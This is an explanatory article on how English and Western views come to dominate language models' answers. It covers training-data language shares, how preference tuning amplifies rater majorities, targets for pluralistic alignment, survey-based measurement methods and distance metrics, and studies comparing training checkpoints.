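# Countering English and Western dominance in AI systems through fairness constraints, adversarial training and dataset refinement

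## How English and Western views come to dominate, and what balance could mean

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, much of it in English. The companies that build the models then tune them with help from fairly small groups of people. On questions where people disagree, the models' answers tend to be closer to opinion in the United States and other Western countries than to opinion elsewhere. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the training data, the training objective or the finished model's outputs. For any of these methods, they need some idea of what the corrected answers should look like.

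International surveys have asked people whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared people's answers with those of a model from Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked. In the United States, 41.2% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35%.

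The country percentages come from answer distributions, which give the share of people, or of model responses, that choose each option. The model's 1.35% is a default answer, given when the prompt names no country, culture or identity. It is about 40 percentage points from the American figure, 47 from the Turkish and 82 from the Russian, so it matches none of them closely. Viewpoint overrepresentation means that a model's answers match some populations much better than others, and it can exist even when they match no population well. Over the full set of 2,556 questions, Durmus and colleagues found the model closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

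Newer models show a similar lean. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and placed the answers on a standard map of world values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all fell in the half that represents self-expression rather than concern with survival. Changing the prompt's tone could move a model by up to 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between countries, so the general direction is much more reliable than any one model's position.

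### Where a skew can enter

Training usually runs in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Each wrong guess leads to a small change in the model's parameters that makes the actual next token more likely. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce views that appear often in the text than views that appear rarely.

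Most models draw their training data mainly from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts at over 300 billion web pages. English accounts for 42.1% of its pages but only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Chinese accounts for 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% and 4.1%. Estimates of English's share of the whole web depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, which accounts for multilingual sites, puts it at about 20% of web pages. This disagreement matters less for training, because a model learns only from the pages that the crawler fetched and the developers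 kept.

The data developers keep for training often has a higher share of English than the web crawl it comes from. In the corpus that *MrBERT* (2026) documents for a deliberately multilingual model, English still makes up 67% of tokens (4.12 of 6.11 trillion). The share was much higher in earlier general-purpose models. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives 92.65% for GPT-3 and 89.7% for Llama 2. Few developers publish such numbers, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them by having each open-weight model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying their languages, assuming the mix resembles the training data. The estimated English share is much higher than in Common Crawl.

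Some of the difference may come from filters, the rules and classifiers developers use to discard pages by domain, keyword or estimated quality. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that methods for pruning low-quality text may not work equally well in every language. Crawls also miss pages behind a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Varieties of English are unevenly represented too. Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British forms of the same words in six pretraining corpora and found the American forms more common in all six.

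Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests by imitating example answers that people or other models have written. Whoever writes the examples decides what a good answer looks like. For instance, a writer can decide, without noticing the choice, whether advice to someone whose parents oppose a marriage should start from the person's own wishes or the family's. Peppin and colleagues describe the available instruction datasets as almost entirely English. In 21 public datasets for instruction and preference tuning, Nayeem and Rafiei found American forms in 76.17% of the places where American and British English differ. Spelling is a clue to whose writing the model imitates, though it doesn't directly show those writers' opinions.

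In preference tuning, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. For the model in the democracy question, the raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Anthropic also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged non-American perspectives, but its default answers still leaned Western.

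A little arithmetic shows how this stage can exaggerate whatever majority the raters happen to form. A common method gives every response a score *r* and fits the scores so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Training then pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty with weight β holds it near its starting point. The optimum multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, even odds become roughly 4,800 to 1, so a 70–30 split among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, but the direction is consistent with Durmus and colleagues' observation that models trained this way spread probability over the options less evenly than models fresh from pretraining. Experiments are needed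 to determine how much each stage contributes in practice.

### Language, knowledge and opinion

Complaints about English dominance often conflate three properties of a model. The first is language ability, such as how well it reads and writes Turkish. The second is cultural knowledge, such as whether it can report what people in Turkey tend to think about religion or work. The third is the opinion it gives when asked about those topics directly. Improving one of these can leave the other two unchanged.

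A model can be fluent in a language without reflecting the opinions of the people who speak it. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers stayed closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values, to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, the default gap between a model's answers and the human distribution was between about 0.31 and 0.37. Asking in the local language narrowed the gap by 0.012 for Gemini and widened it for the other three, by up to 0.034.

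The same experiment also had each model predict how someone from a given country would answer and, separately, answer as if it came from that country. For GPT-5.4, prediction cut the gap from 0.343 to 0.270, while role-play cut it only to 0.313. Prediction also worked better for Gemini and Qwen, while the two prompts did equally well for Claude. So at least three of the models carried information about other countries' views that their default answers did not use. That information was incomplete. All four models did best on religion, but GPT-5.4 missed the high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report.

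A developer's nationality also does not determine whose opinions a model expresses. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese-made models. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10, answering as people of a stated country, sex, age and education. The human average is 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. The worst match between any model and any country was between the Chinese-built Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents. One question and one small model cannot support a general conclusion, but they are enough to show that a model cannot be assumed to reflect the views of the country where it was built.

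### Three targets

"Balanced" can name at least three different goals, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define separately.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political-science term for the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable. For a question *x*, let W(x) be the set of all reasonable answers. A model meets the target if its response covers all of W(x). On the opening question, it would give an American and a Russian the same reply, setting out the cases for democracy and for the economy without quietly picking a side.

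Steerable pluralism concerns steered answers, which a model gives when the prompt asks it to answer as, or for, a named group. The model must answer the question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a nationality or a school of thought. If a user asks how Russians see the choice, the reply should strongly favor the economy but still acknowledge the one in six who did not choose it.

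Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. Here it should give a short answer that varies from run to run, choosing "a strong economy" 41% of the time if the reference is the United States and 83% if it is Russia. If the prompt names no country, somebody has to choose the reference. Pooling just the three countries above gives a target of about 58% if every country counts equally and about 53% if every inhabitant does, and neither weighting is neutral.

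These goals conflict on the same prompt. A model that always presents both sides misses the distributional target, while one that meets it by picking the economy in 41% of its runs never gives a user both sides. A forced-choice survey can't measure Overton pluralism because it leaves no room to present two views.

Each target has a weakness. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Steering a model toward a group's views can produce a caricature of that group. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When told to answer as someone from Russia, it chose that option 73.9% of the time, and its answers barely reflected the 42.1% of Russians who find such sex acceptable. Countries are also coarse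 groups, because views differ widely within them. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that 59% of American Protestants and 34% of American Catholics call homosexuality morally wrong.

The distributional target is a problem when opinions are harmful. In the same Pew Research Center surveys, 96% of Nigerians and 5% of Swedes disapprove of homosexuality. A model that matched Nigerian opinion would voice that disapproval in 96 out of 100 replies, including those to gay Nigerians seeking advice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers, but someone must still decide which answers are reasonable. Simulating a population or piloting a survey, however, requires an accurate match that includes unpleasant opinions.

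### Questions of fact

One objection is that equal representation is the wrong goal for questions that have a true answer. A false claim's popularity in some country is not evidence that it is true, and a model that presented vaccine myths in proportion to how many people believe them would be worse in every country.

The usual reply is to seek balance only on questions without a settled answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable, and therefore subject to balancing, if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population holds it.

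This handles the easy cases. But the definition of "reasonable" accepts popularity in place of evidence, so a widespread false belief qualifies unless verification always takes priority. Many questions also mix facts with values. Comparing democracy with autocracy, for example, involves both whether democracies grow faster, which has the same answer in Ankara and Ohio, and how much growth a person would give up for the vote, which depends on their values. A model can keep the first answer fixed and vary only the second. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, which they say the models of 2024 did poorly.

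Some factual questions have different correct answers in different places, such as which number to call in an emergency or the minimum driving age. Giving the locally correct answer is localisation, which requires knowledge of the place but no balancing of opinions.

### Three families of technique

Dataset refinement means adding, removing, reweighting or relabelling the data a model learns from. For example, a developer might add Turkish newspapers to the pretraining text or give extra weight to preference judgements from countries with few raters.

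A fairness constraint is a condition or penalty in the training objective that limits how much worse the model may do for one group than for another. One version replaces the average error with the highest group error, so training seeks the parameters θ that minimise max_g L_g(θ), where L_g is the error on group *g*.

Adversarial training pairs the main model with a second model, called an adversary. The adversary learns to detect a signal, such as the input language, from the main model's internal representations, while the main model learns to make that signal harder to detect. This helps when the answer should be the same whatever language the question is in, but it can do harm when the answer should depend on who is asking.

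## Measuring whose views a model expresses

Most published claims about whose views a model expresses come from the same procedure. Researchers give the model survey questions that people in many places have answered, turn its replies into a distribution of answers, and measure how far that distribution is from each population's. Two reasonable ways of setting up this procedure can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

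### From survey questions to answer distributions

Surveys are well suited to measuring whose views a model expresses because specialists have already chosen the topics and tested the wording, the answer options are fixed, and thousands of people have responded. Some questions need to be changed for models, though. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) dropped World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer, leaving 143 questions, and changed phrases like "your life" to "human life". Such rewording can make answers less stable. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the survey's original question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life. The reworded question gave the least stable answers of the ten they used. When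 they restored the original wording, the stability of the answers was about average.

Researchers collect default answers by giving the model only the question and its options, sometimes after a neutral line such as "You are an average human being". They collect steered answers by also naming a country or group, for example in a short biography or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat.

A country's answer distribution comes from counting people's answers. A model is a single respondent, so researchers need another way to get percentages from it. The method that takes the least compute uses the model's next-token probabilities. Researchers record how likely the model is to continue with "A", "B" and so on, discard every other continuation, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto,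 2024) found these probabilities badly calibrated in a test with a simulated biased coin. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) notes that they are usually much more concentrated on a few options than human opinion is.

Researchers can instead ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Libovický found that comparing average answers took about 100 repetitions to give stable results and comparing full distributions took several hundred, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

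A third option is to have the model write out the percentages itself. Meister and colleagues found these stated distributions closer to human ones than token probabilities were. They also seem to depend little on phrasing. Liu and colleagues found correlations above 0.96 between the distributions from original and reworded prompts, according to Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. But asking for percentages tests what the model knows about a population, and Meister and colleagues report that a model can state a distribution correctly and still fail to reproduce it when it answers for itself. For judging default answers, repeated sampling is therefore the closest match to what users receive.

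Even the method a model uses to pick each word can greatly change the result. Libovický had a small Mistral model reason before answering and compared its average answers with those of Americans, using the squared difference on a 0-to-1 scale. When the model sampled words at random in proportion to their probability, as chatbots normally do, the difference was 0.022. That is about as close to Americans as other Western publics are; Britain, for example, differs from the United States by 0.009. When the model always took the likeliest next word, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times the difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

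### Measuring the distance

Survey options often have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". A model that answers "a fair amount" when everyone else says "a great deal" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For options numbered 1 to N,

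W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(N−1) − F_Q(N−1)|,

where F_P(k) is the share of P that chose option k or a lower one. The largest possible value is N − 1, when everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last. Dividing by N − 1 gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1, so that questions with different numbers of options can go into one average.

Suppose people choose the four options above in shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and a model chooses them in shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for the people and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the model. The gaps are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, which add up to 1.0, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.33. A model that always picks the first option has running totals of 1, so its gaps are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. These also add up to 1.0, so the distance is again 0.33.

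These two models need very different corrections. The first model's answers are as varied as the people's but lean the opposite way. The second gives the most popular answer and leaves out the 60% of people who chose something else. The score would not change if a correction turned the first model into the second.

Jensen-Shannon similarity treats the options as unordered labels. Let M be the average of P and Q, option by option. The divergence is

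JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i),

with p_i, q_i and m_i the shares of option *i*. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, and 1 minus the distance is the similarity. Shuffling the options in the same way for both groups changes nothing, so "a fair amount" and "not at all" are equally far from "a great deal". This makes the measure suitable for options with no natural order, such as a list of political parties, but wasteful for a scale.

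The two measures can even rank models in opposite orders. The table adds a model that always picks the second option.

| Answers | Average answer | Normalised Wasserstein distance (lower is closer) | Jensen-Shannon similarity (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Always the first option | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
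| Always the second option | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The model that always chooses the second option has the best Wasserstein distance of the three models and the worst Jensen-Shannon similarity. It would look like a perfect match if a study compared only averages. Reporting the average and spread of a model's answers alongside any distance is therefore useful, because they show which way the model leans and whether its answers lack the variety of human opinion.

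All of these measures treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society, for instance, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much the correlations between a model's answers, across repeated runs, differed from those between survey respondents' answers. The difference was 1.62 for the Mistral set-up that had matched American averages so well, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries. The model's answers were much more strongly correlated than people's, so a good match on each question separately did not produce a realistic population.

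### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, one of two datasets from 2023 that set the pattern for later work. It contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The researchers compared the token probabilities of nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their score was 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over questions. They compared refusals separately because "refused" has no place on the scale of answers.

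Every model, by default, matched the general public's views less closely than all 60 groups did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Every model poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

Relative and absolute closeness to political groups need separate attention. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company had tuned with human feedback, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative Americans. OpenAI's ada, which had only been pretrained, scored 0.798 for liberals and 0.811 for the very conservative. The tuned model leaned towards liberals but matched them less closely than ada did.

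Part of the explanation is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by sharpening each group's distribution towards its most common answer, and the model then matched liberals and moderates well. It had reproduced the majority opinion in those groups and left out minority opinions. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. The "always the first option" model in the table fails in the same way. An average over topics can also mislead, because the same model's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

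OpinionQA covers only the United States, so it can't show whether a model favors Western opinion over opinion elsewhere. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA for that comparison, with 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they calculated the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, took the model's token probabilities for the same options, and computed the Jensen-Shannon similarity between the two distributions. They then averaged over questions to get one score per country.

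The ranking, with the United States and other mostly Western countries nearest to the model, largely held when the answer options were shuffled. But it describes a single model from 2023, and most of the questions concern either politics and policy or particular countries and regions. The method also uses a question for a country only if people there answered it, so two countries' scores can rest on different questions. And because Jensen-Shannon similarity ignores how close the answer options are to each other, a model slightly more cautious than a country's respondents could score as badly as one that disagreed with them outright.

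### The cultural map

Because thousands of percentages are hard to take in, many studies reduce them to a point on a map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the most common map, which places countries by their residents' answers to ten questions from values surveys.

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the topics of the five questions used for this axis: happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether security matters more than having a say. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and uses the other five questions, which cover God, abortion,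 national pride, respect for authority and the qualities that children should learn.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses. They first standardised the answers so that every question had the same spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums of the ten answers that captured the most variation between respondents. They rotated these sums to line up with the map's two axes, rescaled and shifted them to fit the published map, and averaged the results for each of 107 countries and territories. To place a model on the map, they put its ten answers through the same calculation.

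Five GPT models from OpenAI all expressed views close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. Naming a country in the prompt narrowed most of these gaps.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) advises reading the map as showing similarity rather than rank, so a position further right is not better. It also notes that the United States lies to the left of Australia and the Nordic countries, partly because of worries about security, such as access to healthcare. A model next to Finland therefore gives answers that are Western but not typically American.

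The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in the ten answers. The map also uses only averages, so a model that gives one fixed reply per question can occupy the same point as a country whose people disagree about everything. A model can also easily fall outside the range of real countries. If it rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, for example, a country could match that average only if every respondent gave the same rating.

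More recent models still show this lean. Daryani and colleagues placed Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 on a simplified map that weights all components equally. They asked each model for the answer distribution of "a population of adults". When the prompt named no country, the models' average distance from the study's 40 countries ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 units. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so the centre would have been a better guess than any model's position. Naming a country reduced the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, but every model except Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression.

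### How much of a model's position is noise

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questioned three assumptions behind this kind of test: that the result reflects the model rather than the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. Nguyen and Ahmad's study of August 2026 measures how far the first assumption holds.

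Nguyen and Ahmad gave the ten map questions to twelve models, using a map calibrated on the 88 countries with complete data. They asked each question with 30 different system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. The prompts paired each of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Friendly prompts invited the model to share its honest thoughts, while combative ones told it to answer directly and decisively. The researchers also repeated each question ten times with one fixed prompt, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

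For each model *m* and question *q*, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across random seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models' average answers differ from one another.

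When asked to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, Mistral-7B gave answers with a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across prompts. The standard deviation of the models' average answers was 1.90. The ratio of noise to the spread between models is therefore (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90, or 3.16, so a single answer from Mistral-7B to this question is almost useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.93 on the same question, but Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its seed, so they recorded its seed noise as zero. Even a little randomness across seeds would have raised the ratio above 1.

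Excluding refusals left 117 usable pairs of model and question. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of them (42%) and was more than twice the signal in 14. The table shows each model's position under the neutral prompts and how many of its questions had a noise-to-signal ratio above 1.

| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular | Questions with noise above signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
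| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 8 |
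| AceGPT-7B | not placed | not placed | 4 of 9 |

Larger and more expensive models are not reliably more stable. GPT-4o was much noisier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini under the same protocol, and the small Qwen2.5-3B was the most stable model. The question on abortion had the highest typical ratio, and the question on the qualities children should learn had the lowest.

Tone affected some models much more than others. Mistral-7B shifted the most, by 2.4 map units, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. With some models, a researcher could therefore change which country the answers appear to resemble by writing a friendlier prompt.

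Models also refuse to answer the questions that separate cultures most. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride. These models would look reliable if a refusal counted as a consistent answer, so Nguyen and Ahmad excluded them from the map.

The ratio has its own weaknesses. It adds the two kinds of noise, which overstates the total if they are independent. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead would lower Qwen2.5-7B's ratio on happiness from 1.26 to about 0.93, below the threshold. A low ratio also does not guarantee stable answers. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57, yet 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed its answer, though usually by a small amount relative to the wide gaps between models. As Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge,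 the ratio measures reliability, so a model could score well by giving perfectly consistent answers that had nothing to do with culture.

The denominator matters more for the question of Western bias. Despite its label, σ_culture measures the spread between models and contains no information about countries. If twelve models all gave nearly the same Swedish-sounding answers, that spread would be tiny and the ratio enormous, although their shared lean would be obvious. A ratio above 1 therefore means that a question can't reliably distinguish one model from another. Testing whether it can distinguish the models from Jordanians would require dividing by the spread between countries.

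The general finding therefore still holds. All ten positions in the table are on the self-expression side, and their average is within 0.39 units of the average position that Tao and colleagues found for GPT models. Mistral-7B would have stayed on that side even if its largest shift had been directly towards survival values. On average, the friendly and combative prompts moved models further towards self-expression. Only Gemma2-2B, at 0.88, is close enough to the middle to leave much doubt about which side it is on.

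However, the finding is narrower than "Western bias" suggests. The models' scores on the vertical axis range from −1.72 to 3.96, with no common lean towards tradition or secularism. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked all their questions in English, even when testing models built for Chinese and Arabic speakers, so the result may not hold in other languages.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the prompts in advance, publishing the noise for each question and leaving out questions with a ratio above 1. The last recommendation is awkward because it would remove four of the ten questions for a typical model, and different ones for different models, so the models could no longer be placed on the same map. Averaging over many prompts and seeds reduces the noise without removing any questions. Controlling the noise matters most in before-and-after comparisons. A developer who retrained a model and saw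 it move two units towards Jordan would need the same prompts in both tests to know that the training had caused the move.

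## Finding the training stage that produces the imbalance

The same imbalance in a finished model can come from different stages of training, and each stage needs a different repair. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a typical American or a typical Jordanian answer to some question, and its developer adds Arabic newspapers to the pretraining text until the Jordanian answer is three times as likely. If 70% of the raters in preference tuning then prefer the American answer, tuning multiplies the odds of that answer by about 4,800, according to the formula given earlier (with β = 0.1), which makes it roughly 1,600 times as likely as the Jordanian answer despite the added newspapers.

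Changing the raters does not fix a gap in the pretraining data, because preference tuning changes how often a model gives responses that it can already produce. If the pretraining data contains almost nothing by Jordanians, raters will rarely see a Jordanian view among the responses, and recruiting Jordanian raters will not change that.

### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Some developers release one after pretraining (the base model), one after instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, and one after preference tuning. Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so researchers can put the same questions to every checkpoint and see where the answers change. If S(c) is the similarity between a checkpoint's answers and opinion in country *c*, the lean towards the United States is

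A(c) = S(US) − S(c),

and a stage's contribution is A(c) after the stage minus A(c) before it. A large lean that already exists in the base model points to pretraining.

The main practical difficulty is that base models continue text and may not answer questions. Asked for the legal drinking age, a base model might continue with a second question. To get answers, researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. They then need to use the same prompt for the later checkpoints, or they may mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of training. They also need to count unanswered questions separately.

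Even a clean comparison of two neighbouring checkpoints shows only at which stage the imbalance changed, not what caused the change. The checkpoints differ in everything the developer did between them, including the choice of examples, the raters and the training settings. Companies rarely release the intermediate checkpoints of their strongest models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open-weight ones.

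### Dialects, languages and opinions in early chat models

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) makes this comparison for nine models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two are base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the others are chat models built on them, some at an intermediate stage of training. For three of the four finished chat models, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings used in preference tuning. All nine models are long out of date, but the results show that one tuning process can affect dialects, languages and opinions differently.

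In the dialect test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word, and had to name the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base version of Llama 2 succeeded about 5% of the time and that of Mistral about 8%, with little difference between dialects. One version of instruction tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect. Tuning still raised accuracy on every dialect. The base models were so bad at the game that they could hardly have shown a gap, so pretraining may have created a difference that only became visible once the models could play.

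The effect on other languages depended on the tuning data. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages, and reading comprehension improved in most of them without falling significantly in any. On a harder task, copying the answer out of a passage, Tülu 2 improved in six of the nine languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six. The developers of both models meant to build English assistants, but 13.1% of Tülu 2's instruction data was in other languages, mostly by accident, while Zephyr's was 99.9% English. All four finished models got worse at the copying task in Bengali. Tülu 2's data contained 71 Bengali examples among more than 1.3 million.

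For opinions, the researchers used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven chosen countries had answered, so every country's score is based on the same questions. The table shows the American advantage, A(c), for Llama 2 in percentage points of similarity.

| Country compared with the United States | Base model | Finished chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
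| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other models followed a similar pattern. All the base models matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion, and all the finished models did the reverse. The advantage over Germany and Australia did not change significantly. These shifts are small. Meta never released the Llama 2 checkpoint between instruction and preference tuning, so the table covers both stages together. Tuned models also concentrate their probability on fewer options, which can change a similarity score by different amounts for different countries even when the favored answer stays the same.

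A chat model does not always take on the biases of the model used to train it. Starling, another of the chat models, learned from a reward model, which scores responses as a rater would. Ryan and colleagues gave this reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched American adults' ratings of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.926). But the finished Starling model ranked countries much like the other Mistral-based models and hardly like its own reward model. This is probably because such questions seldom came up during preference tuning, which left the preferences from pretraining in place.

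### Why so many answers are about Japan

More recent evidence points to instruction tuning, although the country that gains most from it is not Western. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models to choose a place and describe something about it. For example, they asked which traditional dances exist "in region/place" and told the model to be brief and pick the place. They wrote 1,320 such questions on 66 topics, translated them into 24 languages, and put all 31,680 resulting questions to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the countries from each answer, with 98% accuracy in a manual check of 264 answers.

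About two-thirds of the answers concerned a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, the models mentioned Japan 13,261 times, the United States 9,518 times and India 3,940 times. Even in English, they mentioned Japan more often than the United States, 2,893 times to 2,028 in 10,560 answers. Japan was less prominent in politics and history.

These counts measure which countries a model mentions, not whose viewpoints it overrepresents. A model that always uses Japan for examples of festivals may still give American-sounding advice about marriage. Overusing one country in examples is still an imbalance that a developer may want to correct, and an opinion survey would miss it.

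Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of eight open-weight models, in English only. All eight mentioned Japan more often after tuning, and the average rose from 148 mentions to 341 over the 1,320 questions. The researchers also report a sharp rise for the United States, but their counts support this only for some models, and in four of the eight the raw count fell. The average for the United States rose from 299 to 343, while the number of unanswered questions fell from 243 to 13. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26, and mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26.

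Tuning also made the models name more countries (149 on average, up from 116) but spread their mentions less evenly. Evenness, measured by normalised entropy, fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 means one country gets every mention and 1 means all countries get the same number. A developer who counted only the countries named would therefore conclude that tuning had made the models more diverse.

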